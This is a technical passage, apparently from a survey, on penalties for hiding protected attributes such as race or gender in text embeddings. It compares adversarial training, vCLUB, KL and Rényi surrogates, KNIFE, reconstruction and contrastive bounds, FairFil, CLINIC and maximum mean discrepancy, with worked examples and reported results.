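Nobody knows p(s|z) for real embeddings, so in practice a trained classifier has to stand in for it. Write q(s|z) for the probability that this classifier gives to group s, and CE(q) for its cross-entropy, −E[log q(S|Z)]. The cross-entropy exceeds the conditional entropy by the classifier's average error:

CE(q) = H(S|Z) + KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = E[log(p(S|Z) / q(S|Z))]

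The error is never negative, so CE(q) is at least H(S|Z). Subtracting both from H(S) gives

I(Z;S) ≥ H(S) − CE(q)

Apart from the constant H(S), the right side is the adversarial penalty. Adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on mutual information, as Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021), in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations*, point out. (The first line of the inequality in their main text has the wrong sign, but their appendix derives it correctly.)

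Lowering a lower bound on mutual information does not necessarily lower the mutual information itself. In the small example, the best logistic regression gives each group a probability of 50% for every embedding. Its cross-entropy is 0.693 nats, so the bound is 0, although the true mutual information is 0.693 nats. The bound can also be negative. If an adversary that lags behind the encoder gives the true group a probability of 1%, the bound is −3.91 nats, which is correct but useless. The encoder's reward for lowering the bound is therefore unlimited, and it grows with λ. Colombo and colleagues call this the degeneracy of the adversarial loss.

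They also point out that the method assumes the term KL(p‖q) contributes almost nothing to the encoder's gradient. The contribution is exactly zero when the adversary is optimal, because the term is then at its minimum, where its gradient is zero. It may not be negligible when the adversary lags behind the encoder.

### vCLUB, an upper bound until a classifier enters it

An encoder needs a penalty that stays above the mutual information, so that lowering the penalty forces the true value down. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, proposed one called the contrastive log-ratio upper bound:

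CLUB = E[log p(S|Z)] − E[log p(S′|Z)]

Here S′ is the group of another text, drawn at random. The first term is the average log-probability of a text's own group, and the second is the same average with randomly reassigned groups. If the embeddings contain no information about the group, the two terms are equal and CLUB is zero.

CLUB is an upper bound on I(Z;S) because the difference CLUB − I(Z;S) equals E[log p(S′)] − E[log p(S′|Z)], which is never negative. For each group s, p(s) is the average of p(s|z) over all embeddings, and by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

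The formula requires the true probabilities p(s|z). Cheng and colleagues replace them with a trained classifier q and call the result variational CLUB, or vCLUB:

vCLUB = E[log q(S|Z)] − E[log q(S′|Z)]

vCLUB lacks this guarantee, as the small example shows. If q assigns each group a probability of 50% for every embedding, both terms equal ln 0.5 and vCLUB is 0, although the true value is 0.693 nats. If q assigns 99% to the correct group, the first term is ln 0.99 and the second is the average of ln 0.99 and ln 0.01. The difference is about 2.30 nats, more than three times the true value. The original CLUB is no more useful here, because the true probabilities are 0 and 1, so its second term contains the logarithm of zero and the bound is infinite.

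Cheng and colleagues derive the exact error:

vCLUB − I(Z;S) = KL(p(z)p(s) ‖ p(z)q(s|z)) − KL(p(z,s) ‖ p(z)q(s|z))

vCLUB is an upper bound exactly when the classifier's predictions are closer, in KL divergence, to the true relation between Z and S than to independence. A classifier that always predicts 50/50 matches independence perfectly, and its vCLUB is too low by the full 0.693 nats. Cheng and colleagues also prove that if the classifier's own error KL(p‖q) is at most ε, then vCLUB is either an upper bound or within ε of the true value. This guarantee is useful only when the classifier is accurate, and in that case the adversary's lower bound would also be close to the true value.

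For two groups of equal size the formula has a simpler form. Let f(z) be the classifier's log-odds for group 1, log(q(1|z)/q(0|z)). Then

vCLUB = ¼ · (E[f(Z) | S=1] − E[f(Z) | S=0])

The encoder can therefore bring vCLUB to zero by giving both groups the same average log-odds, no matter how much their distributions differ otherwise. If q is a logistic regression, the log-odds f are linear in the embedding, so only the group means matter.

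In adversarial training, the gradient almost vanishes for the most revealing texts. The simpler form shows that the gradient of vCLUB with respect to f is instead the same for every text in a group. Minimizing vCLUB also keeps moving the groups after they have met. vCLUB becomes negative once the classifier is wrong more confidently than it is right, and like the adversarial loss it has no lower limit. Colombo and colleagues compare vCLUB to the earlier penalty by Feutry and colleagues, which avoids this by taking an absolute difference.

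Training with vCLUB closely resembles training with an adversary. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The encoder computes embeddings for a batch of texts.
2. The classifier q takes a step that lowers its cross-entropy on their groups, exactly as an adversary would.
3. The program computes vCLUB with the updated classifier.
4. The encoder takes a step that lowers the task loss plus λ times vCLUB.

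A version that needs less computation, vCLUB-S, compares each text with one randomly drawn group instead of with the groups of the whole batch. Its estimate has the same expected value but more noise.

Cheng and colleagues tested the estimate on synthetic data with known mutual information. It had the lowest bias of the estimators they compared and was usually above the true value. But the true values ranged from 2 to 10 nats, and both variables were continuous with 20 dimensions. Mutual information with a two-valued attribute is at most 0.693 nats, so these tests are weak evidence of how well the estimate works for attributes like gender or race.

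### The KL and Rényi corrections

Colombo and colleagues start from the adversary's cross-entropy and add back the error that adversarial training leaves out. Their derivation bounds the two entropies separately. Let q̄(s) be the average probability that the classifier gives to group s over all embeddings. By the same argument as before, H(S) is at most −E[log q̄(S)]. The conditional entropy is exactly CE(q) − KL(p‖q). Subtracting the second from the first gives

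I(Z;S) ≤ −E[log q̄(S)] − CE(q) + KL(p‖q)

On balanced data, H(S) is known to be 0.693 nats. Substituting this value for the first term turns the inequality into an equation with I(Z;S) on both sides. Mutual information is still just as hard to measure, because all of the difficulty is now in KL(p‖q), which depends on the unknown probabilities p(s|z).

A second version replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence. Write R(z,s) = p(s|z)/q(s|z) for the factor by which the classifier underestimates group s at embedding z. For any α above 1,

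Dα = 1/(α − 1) · log E[R(Z,S)^(α − 1)]

The Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1 and never decreases as α grows, so the result is still an upper bound, though usually a looser one. Larger values of α give more weight to texts for which the classifier assigned the true group a low probability. Colombo and colleagues tried α values of 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8.

The small example shows what the correction would achieve with an exact R. The true value is 0.69 nats in every row.

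| Probability q gives the true group | Adversary's bound, H(S) − CE(q) | vCLUB | With exact KL correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.68 | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| 1% | −3.91 | −2.30 | 0.69 |

vCLUB matches the true value at 80% only by coincidence. The last row shows why the correction should help at large λ. When the encoder makes the classifier confidently wrong, the cross-entropy and the correction rise by the same amount, so the encoder gains nothing.

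### Estimating the correction with a critic

To estimate R, Colombo and colleagues train another network, called a critic, as follows:

1. They collect real pairs (z, s), each an embedding with the actual group of its text.
2. They collect an equal number of artificial pairs, in which the group is a random draw from the classifier's prediction q(s|z).
3. The critic learns to predict whether a pair is real. The best possible critic gives a pair the probability u = p(s|z) / (p(s|z) + q(s|z)).
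4. Solving for the ratio gives R = u/(1 − u).

In the earlier example, the classifier always predicts 50/50. Embedding 0 belongs only to group 1, so every real pair with this embedding has label 1, while only half of the artificial pairs with it do. A pair of embedding 0 and group 1 is therefore real with probability 2/3, and R is 2. The same holds for every real pair in the example, so the correction is ln 2, exactly the amount the classifier missed.

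But a critic is itself a classifier with limited capacity and training. If it has learned nothing, it assigns every pair a probability of one half, so R is 1, the correction is zero, and the estimate is 0 even though the groups are perfectly separable. The theorem covers only the exact ratio, and an error in the critic can make the estimate too high or too low. Colombo and colleagues therefore call the formulas with an estimated R "surrogates" rather than bounds.

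### Results on tweets and restaurant reviews

Colombo and colleagues tested the surrogates on the DIAL tweets, with race as the protected attribute and either sentiment or mention as the target task. They trained a recurrent encoder from scratch for each of several penalty weights, then trained a new attacker on each encoder.

Adversarial training degenerated above λ = 5, where the adversary's gradient overwhelmed the task's. With vCLUB-S, the encoders fell into two regimes. At λ below 1, protection was light, with attackers scoring around 60% and almost no loss on the task. At larger values, attackers dropped to around 50%, but the encoders kept few features useful for the task. This may be partly because vCLUB's gradient does not weaken as the groups approach each other.

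The KL and Rényi surrogates gave intermediate degrees of protection as λ changed, and both reduced the attacker to chance with a loss of about 5% in task accuracy. The Rényi version did slightly better on sentiment. Guessing already scores 50% on these tasks. If the loss is five percentage points, it removes about a sixth of the advantage over guessing from a mention classifier that scores 81.2%, the undefended score in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment. For their sentiment classifier, which scores 67.4%, it removes more than a quarter. The attacker was a single small network, so its failure is weak evidence of protection against stronger ones.

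In further experiments on Yelp restaurant reviews, the target task was to regenerate a review from its embedding and a separate code for the attribute. When the attribute was gender, leakage levelled off at 55% with adversarial training but fell lower with the mutual-information penalties. The adversarial loss degenerated above λ = 1.

With five restaurant categories (Asian, American, Mexican, bars and dessert), adversarial training degenerated at λ = 0.01 and above, and the generated sentences stopped being fluent. The surrogates still allowed gradual control. Colombo and colleagues conclude that adversarial training fails when an attribute has three or more values.

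The comparison supports this only in part. The gender and category experiments used the same collection of reviews, so the difference does not come from the texts. But the type of restaurant determines much of what a review is about, including the dishes it names, whereas the reviewer's gender does not. Hiding the category while keeping the content is therefore harder than hiding gender, whatever the number of classes. A cleaner test would divide a single attribute, such as age, first into two bands and then into five.

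### What samples can and cannot establish

A theorem in McAllester and Stratos (2020), *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, seems to undermine every method of this kind. If a procedure computes a lower bound on mutual information from N ≥ 50 samples, and is right with at least 99% probability whatever the distribution, then the number it returns will almost always be no larger than 2 ln N + 5.

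The proof is a version of the birthday paradox. Suppose one distribution has an enormous number of rare values, and a second replaces them with a smaller set whose size is proportional to N². In N draws from either distribution, a rare value will probably not appear twice, so the samples look alike. The second distribution has an entropy of only about 2 ln N plus a constant, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. A procedure that does not overestimate mutual information for the second distribution therefore cannot return a number larger than this for the first.

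This limit hardly matters for protected attributes. It is 29 nats with the 160,000 training tweets in DIAL and 13.3 nats with a batch of only 64. A binary attribute has at most 0.693 nats of information, and the identity of the author among the 436 users in PAN16 has at most 6.1. The limit matters when two variables share a great deal of information. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of successive video frames, which share more information as the number of objects in the scene grows.

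Penalties also need a reliable upper bound on mutual information, which is harder to get, and a similar argument is much more damaging here. Suppose that Z has a continuous distribution and is independent of S, so their mutual information is zero, and that the groups are of equal size. Now suppose instead that Z has the same distribution, but the embedding space is divided into an immense number of tiny cells, each assigned to one group by a coin toss. The embedding then determines the group, and the mutual information is about 0.693 nats.

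But if the cells are small enough, N samples will almost certainly fall into N different cells, so the data look the same in both cases, as embeddings with apparently random labels. A procedure that gives a reliable upper bound in the second case must therefore return about 0.693 in the first case too, a value that can be given without any data.

So a useful upper bound needs assumptions about the distribution, for example that p(s|z) changes smoothly with z. Colombo and colleagues cite confidence bounds for estimated ratios under smoothness assumptions, but they do not show that a trained text encoder meets those assumptions. The coin-toss encoder is artificial, and an attacker who had only samples could not exploit it either. Still, it shows that there can be no general guarantee, so these penalties have to be judged by attackers' scores.

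### Keeping the classifier and the critic up to date

The corrected penalty also brings back much of the instability of adversarial training. Between encoder updates, Colombo and colleagues run an inner loop that updates the critic, the attribute classifier and the task classifier on a second set of texts. The critic has to adapt to changes in both the encoder and the attribute classifier, because it compares real groups with the classifier's predictions.

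An outdated critic can make the correction too small or even negative, although the true KL divergence is never negative. The encoder can then lower the penalty by moving embeddings to where the critic is wrong, just as it can exploit a lagging adversary. The surrogates did not degenerate in the 2021 experiments, but their formula allows it. Colombo and colleagues used this surrogate as a baseline in the 2022 comparison of penalties and found that its value during training correlated poorly with what new attackers could recover.

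A later experiment on DIAL suggests that the quality of the classifier matters more than the direction of the bound. *A Differential Entropy Estimator for Training Neural Networks* (Pichler, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) introduced KNIFE, an estimator that fits a flexible density p̂(z|s) to the embeddings of each group instead of training a network to predict S. The density is a mixture of many Gaussians whose positions, shapes and weights all adapt during training. KNIFE estimates I(Z;S) as the entropy of all embeddings minus the average entropy within the groups.

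For stability, they compute the overall density p̂(z) as the weighted average of the group densities. The estimate is then the average of log(p̂(Z|S)/p̂(Z)). By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals q(S|Z)/p(S), where q is the classifier that the two densities imply. The estimate is therefore

E[log q(S|Z)] − E[log p(S)] = H(S) − CE(q)

This is the same as the adversary's lower bound, except that q comes from fitting densities rather than from learning to tell the groups apart.

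Even so, KNIFE brought attackers to chance on both tasks with almost no loss of task accuracy. On sentiment, neither the adversary nor CLUB brought attackers to chance. McAllester and Stratos's own estimator also failed there, although Pichler and colleagues computed it the same way as KNIFE except that they used a single Gaussian for each group. This suggests that KNIFE succeeded partly because its densities are more flexible. Its speed may also have helped. In synthetic tests, KNIFE closely followed a changing distribution, which an adversary often fails to do.

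On the mention task, CLUB did reduce prediction of the protected attribute to chance, with almost no loss of task accuracy. This conflicts with the two regimes that Colombo and colleagues found in 2021 on the same tweets with a similar encoder. Those regimes may reflect the settings of one experiment more than a property of vCLUB. Two of the three people who wrote the 2021 paper also worked on KNIFE, and each paper reported the best results for its own new method. A comparison by researchers who had not proposed any of the methods would be more convincing.

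## Mutual-information penalties based on reconstruction or contrast

The penalties above are only as reliable as the classifier that predicts S from Z. Other methods don't use such a classifier. They limit how much information the embedding contains about the text, but reward information that would still be useful to someone who already knew S.

### The reconstruction bound

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, start from an identity that holds for any three variables:

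I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S) + I(Z;S|X)

The last term is zero if the encoder receives only the text, because any other variation in Z is then noise unrelated to S. This leaves

I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S)

Suppose a text consists of just two independent coin flips, its group and its topic. The table gives the three quantities in nats.

| Content of the embedding | Information about the text | The same, if the group is known | Difference, I(Z;S) |
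|---|---|---|---|
| Group and topic | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Topic only | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Group only | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

Encoding the protected group S in the representation Z raises the information Z carries about the input X, but not the information Z carries about X once S is known. Training therefore compresses Z while a second network, the decoder, learns to rebuild X from Z and S. Because the decoder already receives S, encoding the group in Z would use capacity without improving the reconstruction.

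The term I(Z;X|S) equals H(X|S) − H(X|Z,S), and any decoder's cross-entropy is at least H(X|Z,S). If p is the probability that the decoder gives to the actual text, then

I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) − H(X|S) − E[log p(X|Z,S)]

The encoder and decoder both minimize this loss, so they don't compete. The bound is too high if the decoder is poorly trained, whereas a poorly trained adversary underestimates leakage.

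This bound is consistent with the earlier argument that samples alone cannot give a useful upper bound, because calculating its value requires H(X|S), the entropy of the texts within each group, which nobody knows. The encoder does not affect H(X|S), so training can ignore it, but a low loss then does not show how much information about S remains.

### Weak decoders

The bound exceeds the true value by the decoder's average error, measured as the KL divergence between the true distribution of X given Z and S and the decoder's approximation. In the coin-flip example, suppose the embedding contains only the topic, but the decoder assigns probability 0.5 to each topic regardless of the embedding. The bound is then 0.693 nats, although the embedding contains no information about the group. The encoder can lower the penalty only by discarding the topic, so a weak decoder makes the method remove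 content unrelated to the group.

This is a serious problem for text. A decoder that loses 0.1 nats per word loses 2 nats over a 20-word tweet, nearly three times the most information any embedding can contain about a binary attribute. Reconstructing a frozen embedding is easier than reconstructing the words, and a 2026 text autoencoder combines this approach with an HSIC penalty.

Embeddings can still reveal a protected attribute when training minimises a bound of this kind. In *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders*, Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus (2018) trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and treated the digit's identity as the attribute to hide. When the autoencoder did not receive the label, a classifier could identify the digit from the embeddings 97.1% of the time. Giving the label to the decoder reduced this only to 84.1%, while guessing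 would be correct about 10% of the time.

Apart from a constant, the second autoencoder's loss is an upper bound on I(Z;S). The digit's identity carries at most 2.3 nats of information, probably too little to matter much beside the loss from reconstructing 784 pixels. Wang and colleagues brought the classifier close to chance by increasing the weight on compression, but this harmed the model of the images more than adding an adversary did. They trained the classifier alongside the encoder, so a newly trained attacker might have done better.

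### Why the encoder needs noise

The compression term I(Z;X) is useful only if the encoder adds noise. Moyer and colleagues' encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each input and draws Z from the corresponding Gaussian. I(Z;X) is then the average KL divergence between each input's distribution and the mixture of all inputs' distributions. This divergence has no closed formula, so they use the average divergence between the distributions of pairs of inputs in a batch, which has a closed formula and is an upper bound on I(Z;X).

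If two inputs have means 1 apart in one dimension and the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is 1/(2σ²). It is 0.5 nats at σ = 1, 50 at σ = 0.1 and 5,000 at σ = 0.01, and it is infinite without noise.

The exact I(Z;X) is also infinite if X is continuous. Texts are discrete, so for them it is finite but uninformative. A noiseless encoder that gives every text a different embedding has I(Z;X) = H(X), however close together the embeddings are. Its I(Z;S) equals I(X;S), all the information about the group that the text contains. A noiseless encoder can reduce mutual information only by giving different texts exactly the same embedding. Real attackers cannot exploit arbitrarily small differences, so noiseless encoders can still pass tests.

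Any guarantee therefore applies only to the noisy embeddings, and a company that released the Gaussian means instead would lose it. However, noise does not always harm performance on text. Pichler and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with a noisy encoder and a compression penalty, using KNIFE to estimate the entropy of Z. They were trying to reduce overfitting, not to hide an attribute, and accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 69.4% to 72.3%.

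### Results on census and credit records

Moyer and colleagues tested their method on tables of personal data, not on text. On 45,222 US census records, the task was to predict high income while hiding gender. Newly trained classifiers predicted gender with 77.6% accuracy after their method and 88.8% after adversarial training. Always guessing the larger group would give 67.5%. Income accuracy was 84.2% with their method and 83.1% with adversarial training. Their method therefore removed much more information about gender, but the classifiers still scored 10 points above the guessing baseline.

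On 1,000 German credit records with age as the protected attribute, attackers scored 69.8%, below the 72.5% from guessing, but this result is weak because there are so few records. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the low leakage that earlier work reported for the adversarial method, and they suggest that their own attacker may have been stronger.

### Contrast instead of reconstruction

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, replace the decoder with a matching task:

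1. For each record x, the program collects M embeddings from the same group, including the record's own.
2. A simple scoring function f rates how well each embedding fits x.
3. The estimate of I(Z;X|S) is high if the record's own embedding scores well above the others:

I(Z;X|S) ≥ E[log(exp f(Z,X,S) / ((1/M) · Σj exp f(Zj,X,S)))]

All the candidates belong to the same group, so knowing the group doesn't help with the matching. The scoring function only has to tell records apart, which is much easier than rebuilding them. For I(Z;X), Gupta and colleagues use the divergence between each record's Gaussian and a fixed standard normal distribution, which also gives an upper bound.

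The matching estimate cannot exceed ln M, which is 4.16 nats for 64 candidates. If an embedding carries more information than this for distinguishing records, the compression term penalizes the extra information, but the matching estimate does not increase to offset the penalty. A weak decoder causes the same problem.

Gupta and colleagues also found that the two terms needed different weights, and they doubled the weight on the matching term. Even with perfect estimates, the penalty is then I(Z;X) − 2·I(Z;X|S), which equals I(Z;S) − I(Z;X|S) and can be far below I(Z;S). Their theorem that low I(Z;S) limits the demographic parity gap still holds, but the penalty they trained with is no longer an upper bound on I(Z;S).

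Gupta and colleagues tested their method on census records, with gender as the protected attribute, and on health records from about 51,000 patients, with age in nine bands as the protected attribute. They summarised the trade-off between accuracy and the parity gap in a score from 0 to 1. Their method scored 0.307 on the census data and 0.319 on the health data, compared with 0.182 and 0.191 for Moyer and colleagues' method. Part of the gain came from giving S to the task classifier during training, which encourages Z to keep information about Y that S does not supply. The contrastive term also reached lower parity gaps than reconstruction in a direct comparison.

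They also found that a newly trained attacker can miss a leak simply because the embeddings haven't been scaled. Some adversarially trained embeddings seemed to hide the attribute, but an attacker no more complex than the original adversary could easily predict it once each coordinate was standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

None of the fairness results so far in this section come from text. The text methods below use related estimators but lack the reconstruction bound's guarantee.

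### FairFil: matching sentences with swapped gender words

*FairFil* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2021) trained a one-layer network, the filter, to transform sentence embeddings from a frozen BERT. Sentence pairs were built by replacing gendered words with their counterparts, such as "he" with "she". The training sentences came from five collections totaling 183,060 sentences.

The loss has two parts. InfoNCE, the ordinary form of the matching estimate above, rewards high mutual information between the filtered embeddings of the two sentences in a pair. The CLUB penalty reduces the mutual information between a filtered embedding and the embedding of a gendered word in the sentence. Training also needs a scoring network for InfoNCE and a network for CLUB that predicts the word's embedding, but only the filter is kept afterwards.

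The matching term alone does not force the filter to remove gender. Every swap reverses the gender, so a scoring network could learn to match a sentence containing "he" with one containing "she". Keeping gender would then help the matching. The filter still reduced the measured bias without CLUB, although adding CLUB reduced it further.

Cheng and colleagues measured bias with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which compares how closely sentences with male and female words or names resemble sentences about subjects such as career and family. A score of zero means no average difference. Matching alone reduced the mean absolute score over six tests from 0.354 to 0.179, and adding CLUB reduced it to 0.150. Sent-Debias, which subtracts a few linear directions, reached 0.256.

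They then fine-tuned BERT on three tasks with the filter fixed.

| Task | Accuracy, BERT | Accuracy, FairFil | Bias score, BERT | Bias score, FairFil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 92.7% | 91.6% | 0.291 | 0.182 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 57.6% | 56.5% | 0.181 | 0.120 |
| Question answering | 91.3% | 90.8% | 0.365 | 0.222 |

Some associations increased, which the averages do not show. After fine-tuning for sentiment, the association between gendered terms and career or family rose from 0.010 to 0.377. Cheng and colleagues did not train an attacker to predict gender, so it is unknown how much gender information remains. SEAT measures only average similarities to a few chosen subjects, so an embedding could score zero and still reveal gender in other ways. The debiasing method also assumes that bias comes only from gendered words, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found substantial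 gender gaps after deleting such words from biographies.

### Using names in place of protected attributes

Employers often cannot collect applicants' gender or ethnicity, and some countries prohibit it. Hemamou and Coleman (2022), in *Delivering Fairness in Human Resources AI*, therefore penalised the mutual information between Z and an embedding of the candidate's name. They compared InfoNCE, CLUB and KNIFE as penalties but did not include an adversary.

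InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information, which suits Gupta and colleagues, who subtract it, and FairFil, which maximises it. Used directly as a penalty, it has the same weakness as adversarial training, though it can still work in practice. When Pichler and colleagues used it to penalise information about race in the DIAL sentiment experiment, it reduced a newly trained attacker to chance, but task accuracy fell by about 10%, whereas with KNIFE it hardly fell.

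Names are harder to handle than a binary attribute because KNIFE needs only one density for each group when S is binary, but for a continuous variable such as a name embedding, a network has to produce a different density for every value. Hemamou and Coleman therefore also tried compressing each name embedding from 100 numbers to 12 or 16. They trained two projection networks to keep what the name shared with the CV or biography, then froze the name projection. Each penalty needed its own estimation network.

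In one experiment on Bias in Bios, Hemamou and Coleman trained a small encoder to turn the output of distilRoBERTa, a frozen language model, into 50 numbers for predicting profession. They then trained new logistic-regression and boosted-tree attackers to predict the protected attribute. The table shows the results at λ = 1. AUC is the probability that an attacker ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, and guessing gives 0.5. Task accuracy is the share of each profession's members that the classifier identified correctly, averaged across professions.

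| Penalty | Name embedding | Task accuracy | Gender AUC | Ethnicity AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | Full | 69.4% | 0.766 | 0.633 |
| CLUB | Full | 68.9% | 0.750 | 0.631 |
| KNIFE | Full | 35.5% | 0.825 | 0.613 |
| InfoNCE | Compressed | 67.8% | 0.775 | 0.628 |
| CLUB | Compressed | 58.8% | 0.765 | 0.617 |
| KNIFE | Compressed | 70.4% | 0.765 | 0.639 |

Compression fixed KNIFE's poor performance but worsened CLUB's, perhaps because the compressed names fit CLUB's Gaussian assumption poorly. Gender remained easy to predict in every case. Raising λ to 5 with InfoNCE and compressed names lowered the gender AUC to 0.663, but task accuracy fell sharply to 34.2%.

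The decisions did become more equal between the genders. The typical true-positive-rate gap fell from about 0.15 without a penalty to about 0.10 at λ = 1 or 2 for the better estimators. The ethnicity gap hardly changed, but this result is hard to interpret because the ethnicity labels were another model's predictions from the names, reduced to white and non-white.

The other experiment used 24,000 synthetic CVs with deliberately biased scores. Hemamou and Coleman describe the best results for gender as nearly perfect privacy, but the lowest gender AUC in their results table is 0.675, well above chance.

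Recent work uses similar penalties outside text. *LEGO* (2025) applies vCLUB to the user embeddings of recommender systems and keeps each new embedding within a fixed distance of the original to protect recommendation quality. Its argument assumes a suitable classifier, because vCLUB is not an upper bound without one.

### CLINIC: removing the attribute within each task label

*A Novel Information-Theoretic Objective to Disentangle Representations for Fair Classification* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2023) targets I(Z;S|Y), the information that Z gives about S once the task label Y is known. Conditioning on Y is meant to protect task accuracy when S and Y are associated.

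The CLINIC penalty needs no auxiliary network. For each text, it rewards similarity to texts with the same task label from the other group, and penalises similarity to texts with a different label. A stricter version penalises similarity only to differently labelled texts from the text's own group. Similarity is the dot product of two embeddings, divided by an adjustable constant called a temperature.

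CLINIC does not measure I(Z;S|Y) directly. The part that draws the groups together averages dot products, so it depends only on the two groups' mean embeddings within each label and is unaffected by other differences between the groups. Colombo and colleagues prove a lower bound on the information shared between embeddings from the two groups, not an upper bound on I(Z;S|Y), so a low penalty does not guarantee that little information about S remains.

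They fine-tuned BERT on the DIAL tweets with race as the protected attribute, and trained an attacker from scratch for each encoder. They report one selected value of λ for each method.

| Method | Sentiment accuracy | Leakage | Mention accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.2% | 76.7% | 82.7% | 79.1% |
| Adversary | 74.8% | 72.7% | 82.6% | 74.6% |
| Rényi surrogate | 74.5% | 70.1% | 74.9% | 55.0% |
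| Contrast ignoring Y | 74.5% | 66.8% | 76.6% | 66.6% |
| CLINIC | 73.5% | 58.3% | 81.6% | 52.0% |
| CLINIC, stricter version | 75.1% | 69.4% | 75.0% | 50.0% |

On the mention task, CLINIC removed nearly all the leakage that this attacker could detect, while lowering accuracy by only about one point. It also reduced the typical true-positive-rate gap from 41.6 to 6.1 points. Removal was harder on the sentiment task, where no method brought the attacker's accuracy near chance. CLINIC took about 9% less time per epoch than adversarial training and 18% less than training with the Rényi surrogate.

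The reason for CLINIC's advantage is less clear. In the usual balanced version of DIAL, race and the task label are independent, so removing race doesn't have to remove information about the task. CLINIC also uses the task labels to push different classes apart, which gives the encoder extra training on the task. This may explain why a recurrent encoder's sentiment accuracy unexpectedly rose from 62.7% to 79.9% under the stricter version, higher than that of undefended BERT. A baseline with the same extra training but no attempt to hide race would help separate the two effects.

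Colombo and colleagues also used reviews from the website TrustPilot, with the reviewer's age or gender as the attribute. Attackers reached only 53.8% on an undefended BERT, and nearly every method brought them down to 50%, so these data hardly distinguish the methods.

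## Maximum mean discrepancy: how it compares two groups and when it misleads

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the two groups' embeddings directly, without an auxiliary network that the encoder could exploit. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues proposed it in *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem* (2006) as a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Their longer paper, *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012), contains most of the theory.

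### Kernels and average features

In the earlier example, z is −1 or +1 with equal probability in group 0 and always 0 in group 1. The average of z is 0 in both groups, but the average of z² is 1 in group 0 and 0 in group 1.

A kernel allows this kind of comparison with a very large number of features because the program only has to compute the kernel, not the features themselves. A kernel is a function k(a, b) that scores the similarity of two embeddings and equals the inner product of their feature vectors, φ(a)·φ(b). For example, if a and b are single numbers, the kernel (1 + ab)² expands to 1 + 2ab + a²b², so the feature vector of a is (1, √2·a, a²).

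Most work uses the Gaussian kernel:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2σ²))

The Gaussian kernel is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls, with a value of 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at 3σ. The kernel's feature vector is infinitely long.

MMD is the distance between the groups' average feature vectors, μ0 and μ1:

MMD = ‖μ1 − μ0‖

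With the linear kernel ab, the only feature is z itself, so MMD is the distance between the two groups' means, which is 0 in the example. With (1 + ab)², the average feature vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), and MMD is 1. But MMD with this kernel would still be 0 for groups that have the same mean and variance and differ only in the shape of their distributions.

Multiplying out the square removes the feature vectors from the formula, because the inner product of two averages is the average kernel value over all pairs:

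MMD² = E[k(Z0, Z0′)] + E[k(Z1, Z1′)] − 2 · E[k(Z0, Z1)]

Z0 and Z0′ are independent embeddings from group 0, and Z1 and Z1′ are independent embeddings from group 1. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. Colombo and colleagues (2022) call the right-hand side MMD rather than squared MMD, so their experiments presumably use squared MMD as the penalty.

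In the example with a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, two embeddings from group 0 are equal half the time and 2 apart otherwise, so their average similarity is ½ · (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.568. Embeddings from group 1 are always equal, which gives 1. Embeddings from different groups are always 1 apart, with similarity exp(−½) = 0.607. The result is

MMD² = 0.568 + 1 − 1.213 = 0.355

### An adversary with an exact solution

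MMD also has a second definition, which makes it easier to compare with adversarial training. It is the largest difference in group averages that any function f in a restricted class can produce:

MMD = max over f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1: E[f(Z1)] − E[f(Z0)]

Each f is a weighted sum of the kernel's features, f(z) = v·φ(z), and its norm ‖f‖ is the length of v. With a Gaussian kernel, a function that changes sharply over distances much shorter than σ has a large norm, so limiting the norm to 1 allows only smooth functions.

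The two definitions agree because the difference in averages equals v·(μ1 − μ0). Among vectors of length 1, this is largest when v points along μ1 − μ0, and it then equals the distance between the averages. The best function therefore has a closed form. Apart from a scaling factor, it is

w(t) = E[k(Z1, t)] − E[k(Z0, t)]

Gretton and colleagues call this the witness function. It is high where group 1's embeddings are concentrated and low where group 0's are. In the example with σ = 1, it is 0.394 at z = 0 and 0.039 at z = ±1. The difference, 0.355, is MMD². An attacker who predicted group 1 whenever w exceeded 0.2, and group 0 otherwise, would always be right.

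MMD training pits an encoder against an adversary, but it computes the best adversary exactly at every step, so the adversary cannot lag behind the encoder. The gradient moves group 1's embeddings down the slope of the witness function w and group 0's embeddings up it. The encoder also gets no reward for making the adversary confidently wrong, because the true MMD² is never negative and its gradient is zero when the two distributions match. The disadvantage is that the adversary must come from a fixed class of smooth functions, while an attacker can use any function.

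### Estimating MMD from a batch

During training, the program has only a batch of texts, with n0 from group 0 and n1 from group 1. The usual estimate averages the kernel over pairs:

MMD²ᵤ = 1/(n0(n0 − 1)) · Σi≠j k(zi, zj) + 1/(n1(n1 − 1)) · Σi≠j k(z′i, z′j) − 2/(n0·n1) · Σi,j k(zi, z′j)

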